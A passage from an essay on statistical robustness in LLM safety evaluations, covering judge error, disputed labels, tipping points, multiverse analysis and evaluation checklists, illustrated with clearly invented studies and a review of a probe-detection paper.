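The uncorrected verdicts can't provide these distributions, which usually come from validation studies, as the review *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* points out. *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* uses the method to correct infection counts and explains that it is called semi-Bayesian because researchers choose the distributions in advance but don't formally update them with the data.

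In the invented study, suppose that only judge 1's specificity on the defended system is uncertain, and that every value from 0.75 to 0.95 is equally likely. If we ignore random variation in the harm rates, there is a 37.5% chance that the specificity is below the tipping point of 0.825, which would mean the defence is helpful. If the distribution is instead a triangle over the same range with its peak at 0.90, the chance falls to about 19%. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the researchers assume about the judge.

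Researchers also have to decide whether to link the error rates drawn for the two systems. If both systems get the same error rates in every round, the correction can't reverse the difference between them unless the judge does worse than chance, so a consistent direction across rounds doesn't confirm the result. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* reports the analysis both with the same error rates for the groups being compared and with different ones.

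Some draws produce impossible results, such as a negative harm rate. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads brain scans, discarded such draws and reported how many remained. A high share of discarded draws shows that the assumed error rates don't fit the data.

### What each method allows a study to claim

The three methods support different statements about the invented study:

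| Method | Assumption about judge 1 | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | Sensitivity at least 0.85 and specificity at least 0.90 on each system | The effect is between a 6.1-point reduction and a 19.9-point increase |
| Tipping point | All other error rates are 0.90 | The defence increases harm unless specificity on the defended system is 0.825 or lower |
| Distribution | As above, with specificity on the defended system equally likely to be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.95 | The chance that the defence increases harm is 62.5% |

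Bounds support the strongest claim when they all point in the same direction, because the result then holds for every combination of error rates that meets the minimum values. They don't show which values inside the range are more likely, so the middle of the range is not a best estimate. In this case, the bounds can't show whether the defence works.

Researchers can calculate a tipping point without assuming a value for the judge error rate they are varying. Readers can compare 0.825 with whatever evidence they have about the judge's specificity, but they can't tell from the number alone whether a specificity that low is plausible.

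A distribution gives a probability, which helps someone decide whether to deploy the defence. But that probability depends partly on the researchers' beliefs about the judge, so readers who disagree with those beliefs have little reason to accept it. Reporting a tipping point as well lets those readers apply their own beliefs. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* uses both methods. The researchers drew the sensitivity of stress diagnoses 20,000 times from a distribution between 0.75 and 0.95, and calculated how many undiagnosed cases would bring the true effect to each of several larger sizes.

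Researchers should choose the distribution before they calculate the tipping point. Otherwise, they could make a reversal seem almost impossible by choosing a distribution that puts little probability beyond that point.

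## How a study can show that its result holds under each convention

Depending on the labelling convention, the invented study of a defence shows either less harm or more. Choosing the best convention doesn't solve this, because readers may reasonably prefer another. But researchers can show how much their claim depends on the choice:

1. State the main claim as a sign, a size, a ranking or a threshold.
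2. Before seeing any results, name the primary convention and list the alternatives.
3. Decide, also in advance, what will count as the claim holding.
4. Keep every judge's verdict on every response.
5. Have people label a random sample of responses from each system, without knowing the system or the judges' verdicts.
6. Recompute the claim under every convention on the list.
7. Report all the results with their intervals, and the tipping points.

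What to check in step 6 depends on the claim. If the claim is that a defence reduces harm, every difference must be negative. If the claim is that it reduces harm by at least 10 points, the smallest reduction must be at least 10 points. For a ranking, researchers have to check the order of each pair of systems. If the claim is that fewer than 5% of responses are harmful, the highest rate must be below 5%. A rule for step 3 could be that the defence reduces harm if the 95% interval is below zero under every convention on the list. If the interval is below zero only under the primary convention, the researchers would name that convention whenever they state the result.

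Stating a hypothesis in advance is not enough. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) argues that it can even drive researchers to construct data that support it. Researchers who have promised to test whether a defence reduces harm can still count disputed responses as nonharmful after reading them. They will also meet cases that their definition doesn't cover, and rulings on such cases moved one of Bin Safi's rates by 16 points. It is safest to make these rulings without knowing which system produced a response, and to report the rates from before and after the rulings.

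Step 4 matters because researchers often can't correct a comparison afterwards. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments partly because the logs from earlier experiments weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A useful record includes the prompt, the system, the judge's version, its raw score or category, any repeated or missing verdicts, and the human label if there is one. Publishing this record doesn't require publishing harmful text. Bin Safi released the labels, individual votes and grading instructions but restricted access to the responses.

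### The results table for the invented study

The table applies step 6 to the invented study. Both corrections use judge 1's verdicts. The shared correction uses 200 labelled responses from the undefended system, and the separate correction uses 200 from each system. The intervals treat all responses as independent.

| Invented data | Undefended | Defended | Defended minus undefended | 95% interval |
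|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed counted as nonharmful | 20% | 12% | −8 points | −12.5 to −3.5 |
| Disputed counted as harmful | 30% | 36% | +6 points | +0.2 to +11.8 |
| Disputed left out | 22.2% | 15.8% | −6.4 points | −11.7 to −1.1 |
| Judge 1, shared correction | 20% | 27.5% | +7.5 points | +0.4 to +14.6 |
| Judge 1, separate corrections | 20% | 17.1% | −2.9 points | −14.8 to +9.0 |

The claimed benefit is not robust. Four of the five intervals exclude zero, two in each direction, so researchers who chose a convention after seeing the results could report either a statistically significant reduction or increase in harm.

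The study also should not conclude that the defence helps because three of the five rows favour it. All five results come from the same verdicts, and adding another version of one convention would change the count without adding evidence. The study can instead report the conditions under which the defence reduces harm. If the harmful fraction of disputed responses is the same in both systems, the defence reduces harm as long as that fraction is below 57%. On judge 1's verdicts alone, when the judge's sensitivity on both systems and its specificity on undefended responses are 0.90, the defence reduces harm only if the judge's specificity on defended responses is below 0.825.

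The last row deserves the most weight, because it doesn't depend on judge 1 making errors at the same rates on both systems. But its interval is too wide to show the direction of the effect, and would still be too wide if people labelled all 1,000 responses. The margin of error would then be about 4.8 points, which is more than the estimated effect of 2.9 points. Reducing the margin to 2.9 points would take about 1,400 human-labelled responses from each system.

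### A second invented study

In another invented study, two judges grade 500 responses with a defence and 500 without it. They agree that 200 undefended and 40 defended responses are harmful, and they disagree about another 40 undefended and 60 defended responses.

| Invented data, second study | Undefended | Defended | Defended minus undefended | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed counted as nonharmful | 40% | 8% | −32 points | −36.9 to −27.1 |
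| Disputed counted as harmful | 48% | 20% | −28 points | −33.6 to −22.4 |
| Disputed left out | 43.5% | 9.1% | −34.4 points | −39.7 to −29.1 |
| Disputed resolved against the claim | 40% | 20% | −20 points | −25.5 to −14.5 |

The last row counts every disputed undefended response as nonharmful and every disputed defended one as harmful. Even then, the defence reduces harm by 20 points, so no treatment of the disputes can reverse the result, including one that differs between the systems. As in the first study, the defended system has more disputes, but here the undefended system has 160 more responses that both judges call harmful, and there are only 100 disputes in total.

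Other claims about the same data do not hold under every convention. A claimed reduction of at least 25 points fails in the last row. A claim that fewer than 10% of defended responses are harmful is true if disputed responses are counted as nonharmful or left out, but false if they are counted as harmful.

The result could still be wrong if the judges agree on wrong labels. In the last row, 200 undefended responses and 100 defended ones count as harmful. The gap would disappear if 100 of the 400 defended responses (25%) that neither judge flagged were actually harmful, or if 100 of the 200 undefended responses (50%) that both flagged were actually harmless. A mixture of these errors totaling 100 would have the same effect. Published error rates for undisputed verdicts vary too much to rule this out. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study of layered safeguards, an annotator rejected 17 of 80 unanimous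 verdicts, whereas in the data from Wan and colleagues, at most 7 of 928 were wrong.

A fairly small check can help. Suppose people read 50 responses from each of these two groups and find 2 hidden harms among the defended ones and 4 false alarms among the undefended ones. The upper ends of the 95% intervals are 13.7% and 19.2%, or about 55 and 38 responses, which total 93 of the 100 errors needed. The defence would then still look slightly better even if every dispute were resolved against it. This calculation leaves out chance variation in the 500 test responses and assumes that the people reading the responses don't miss the same harms as the judges.

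### Multiverse analysis

Recomputing a result under every reasonable choice is an established method in psychology. In *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) point out that researchers have to decide which cases in the raw data to exclude and how to code the rest, and that each combination of decisions gives a different data set and possibly a different result. A multiverse analysis runs the same test on all of these data sets. They apply it to the effect of fertility on religiosity and political attitudes, and show that analysing a single data set can be misleading.

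The raw data in a safety evaluation are the responses and verdicts. Analysing them under every combination of five labelling conventions, three cut-off scores and two treatments of missing verdicts would give 30 results. A table of 30 results is hard to read, so researchers often plot them. Specification-curve analysis sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks beneath each one the choices that produced it. According to *Multiverse analysis*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of open-science terms, the closely related multiverse analysis uses a histogram and a tile plot instead.

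Steegen and colleagues point out that a multiverse analysis also shows which choices affect a result most. In the first invented study, counting disputes as harmful instead of nonharmful moves the difference by 14 points, and correcting each system separately instead of applying a shared correction moves it by 10.4. Leaving disputes out instead of counting them as nonharmful moves it by only 1.6. The researchers should therefore spend their human labels on the disputed responses and on judge 1's errors in each condition.

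Some combinations deserve more attention than others. If labels from both systems show that a judge's specificity differs between them, applying the same correction to both is no longer reasonable. Researchers can still report the result of doing so, but they should explain why it carries less weight.

### A published check of disputed labels

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) includes a label-sensitivity analysis of this kind, although for harmful requests rather than responses. The study tests probes, small classifiers that detect harmful requests from a language model's internal activations. The test data are 450 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one request might seek to deploy malware and the other to analyse it in an authorised investigation. Schwarz labelled all 900 requests by hand.

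The main claim is that probes which separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly on ordinary test data do much worse on these pairs. Schwarz measures this with AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Across five probes, AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on ordinary data to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original cut-offs, the probes blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in that set.

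To check Schwarz's labels, GPT-5.6 Sol judged each of the 900 requests separately, without seeing the labels or results. It agreed with the labels on 848 requests (94.2%). Another 34 received no yes-or-no verdict, because the judge was uncertain or the call was blocked. The other 18 verdicts contradicted the labels.

Schwarz defined two subsets before looking at these verdicts. The consensus subset drops a pair if the judge contradicted the label of either request. The strict subset also drops pairs in which either request lacks a yes-or-no verdict. The table gives the largest change in any of 28 results, from seven detectors (the five probes and two classifiers that use only the wording) on four sets of pairs.

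| | Consensus subset | Strict subset |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept, out of 450 | 432 | 402 |
| Largest change in AUROC | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| Largest change in the share of harmless requests blocked | 1.4 points | 3.6 points |

Every probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.139 on the main set, six times the largest change in the table. So the main claim still holds when the disputed pairs are left out.

But leaving disputes out is only one convention, and Schwarz did not recalculate the results with the judge's labels in place of the original ones. A rough calculation suggests that doing so wouldn't have changed the conclusion. If the 18 contradictions were spread evenly, about 3 would fall in the main set of 70 pairs. Even if those three requests had the most misleading scores possible, reversing their labels would raise a probe's AUROC by about 0.04. The change could be larger if most of the contradictions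 were in that set.

A more specific claim in the paper is less secure. Schwarz reports that three of the five probes met all the criteria for an "Entanglement Wall". One criterion is that the lower confidence limit of an error rate must exceed 0.20. The lowest limit among the three probes was 0.229, and estimates of that error rate changed by up to 0.025 in the strict subset. The published check gives only the largest changes, without confidence intervals, so it doesn't show whether all three probes would still qualify.

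The consensus subset also can't show that the remaining labels are right, because the judge followed written rules, as Schwarz had, and no second person labelled the requests. Schwarz acknowledges both limits. In a separate check, the judge rated the two requests in a pair as similar in form only 72% of the time, and neither subset excludes pairs for differing in form. The analysis therefore supports the narrow claim that the few contested labels don't explain the fall in AUROC.

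### What published checklists ask for

Four recent papers list what an evaluation should report, and their lists overlap less than one might expect. Fiedler lists seven items, mostly about correcting for judge error. Fiedler says researchers should state whether their rates are corrected and how, whether they are estimating one rate or comparing two, and whether the systems share a calibration set. They should also report confidence intervals and which sources of random variation these cover, the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, and the difference in J between systems. If these figures look bad, they should weaken the claim instead of searching for the method that gives the most favourable estimate.

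Bin Safi's eight items describe how the labels came about:

- the exact judge, its size, and how the study combined repeated verdicts
- the number of responses each judge put in each category
- the full grading instructions, and how much any revision changed the rates
- the rule for answers that neither refuse nor deliver anything harmful
- the temperature settings, and how often the judge disagreed with itself
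- the source of the harmful requests
- the design of any human labelling, or a statement that there was none
- the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate together

Bin Safi's own study meets all of these except the first, because two providers don't disclose the size of their models. It also shows why a judge's disagreement with itself is worth reporting. The reference judge's three verdicts differed on 12.1% of the responses in the Qwen set, but the compliance rate stayed between 16.6% and 17.0% whichever verdict was used. The same rate of disagreement would matter much more in a result based on a few dozen responses.

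More broadly, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, make sure that the rates they compare measure the same thing, check that complying with the test prompts would be harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. No labelling convention can correct for poor prompts, such as those they found in a published study. By their reading of OpenAI's policy, complying would clearly violate it for only one of the study's ten prompts on political activities, and clearly would not for two.

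Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, propose that every new attack or defence come with a small human check of the judge, for instance on 100 examples, and with results from several widely used judges. When they compared two such judges on 5.3 million responses, the results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models.

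| Checklist | Human labels | Judge errors by system | Results under alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiedler | Size and design of the calibration set | Yes, with intervals | Not required |
| Bin Safi | Details of any labelling, or a statement that there was none | Not required | Compliance and non-refusal rates |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Needed to assess the judge, but no number given | Yes, and by attack | Not required |
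| Beyer and colleagues | For example, 100 per new attack or defence | Only a check on the new method | Several judges |

None of the four recommends recomputing the main claim under different treatments of disputed responses or reporting a tipping point. This matters because the other checks can miss a problem. In the first invented study, J is 0.80 without the defence and 0.70 with it. With 200 labels per system, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −0.26 to +0.06, so Fiedler's test for a difference in J would probably not detect the problem. Reporting results from both judges, as Beyer and colleagues recommend, would reveal it, because the two sets of results show effects in opposite directions.

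What 100 human labels can establish depends on the size of the effect. In the second invented study, 100 labels were enough to make a reversal unlikely. In the first, suppose people label 100 random defended responses and judge 1 classifies 66 of the 83 nonharmful ones correctly. The interval for its specificity runs from about 0.70 to 0.87, which includes the tipping point of 0.825, so the labels would not settle whether the result holds. The 100 responses should be a random sample, because checking only flagged ones would not reveal harmful responses that the judge missed.

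### Objections

A longer list of conventions gives researchers more results to choose from, which could encourage selective reporting. Publishing the whole table mostly removes this risk. Researchers can still slant the list itself, for example by including four lenient conventions and one strict one. A list that always includes the strict convention for the claim is harder to slant this way. Researchers can also involve other people in the analysis. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Explore the Impact of Different Data-Processing and Analysis* (2025) gives step-by-step instructions for this and presents it as a way to increase objectivity.

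Extreme conventions might also lead readers to dismiss sound results. Few people would believe that every disputed response is harmful in one system and harmless in the other, so a claim that fails only under that assumption may still be right. Readers can compare a study's tipping point with the harmful fraction found when people reviewed real disputes. That fraction was 35% in the data from Wan and colleagues, 40% in the study of disability harms, and 58% on one benchmark for software agents, while on two others every disputed episode was harmful. The first invented study's tipping point of 57% is well within that range, so its reversal can't be dismissed as the product of an extreme assumption. If a study's tipping point were 95%, its authors could reasonably argue that the claim holds, provided they had set a plausible range in advance.

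Human labels are expensive, especially for small research groups, but Beyer and colleagues consider 100 checks manageable. Much of the procedure, such as storing verdicts and recomputing rates, needs no new labels and costs almost nothing. Researchers who can't afford any labels can still make a narrower claim, such as that the defence lowers the rate according to both judges.

Beyer and colleagues also give a counterargument to their own position. Automated judges may be flawed, but they are the only practical way to evaluate at scale, and other fields have advanced quickly despite flawed measures. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly while researchers used metrics that often disagreed with human perception. The argument is fair for large improvements, which would probably show up under most judges, but it gives little reason to trust a difference of a few points between two defences.

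The hardest objection to answer is that some disputes have no correct resolution. People disagree about whether a response is stereotyping or hateful, and more labels won't settle what those words should mean. Beyer and colleagues suggest limiting the prompts in jailbreak benchmarks to content that most or all developers consider harmful. That would reduce disputes but leave some harms unmeasured, including many of the subtler ones in the study of disability harms.

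A study can instead report a separate result for each definition, without averaging the results or asking an adjudicator to choose. A defence might reduce the number of responses that contain usable instructions but increase the number that discuss a harmful topic in general terms. The two results would have opposite signs, and both could be correct. Someone worried about practical misuse would rely on the first, and a company that doesn't want its product to discuss the topic at all would rely on the second.
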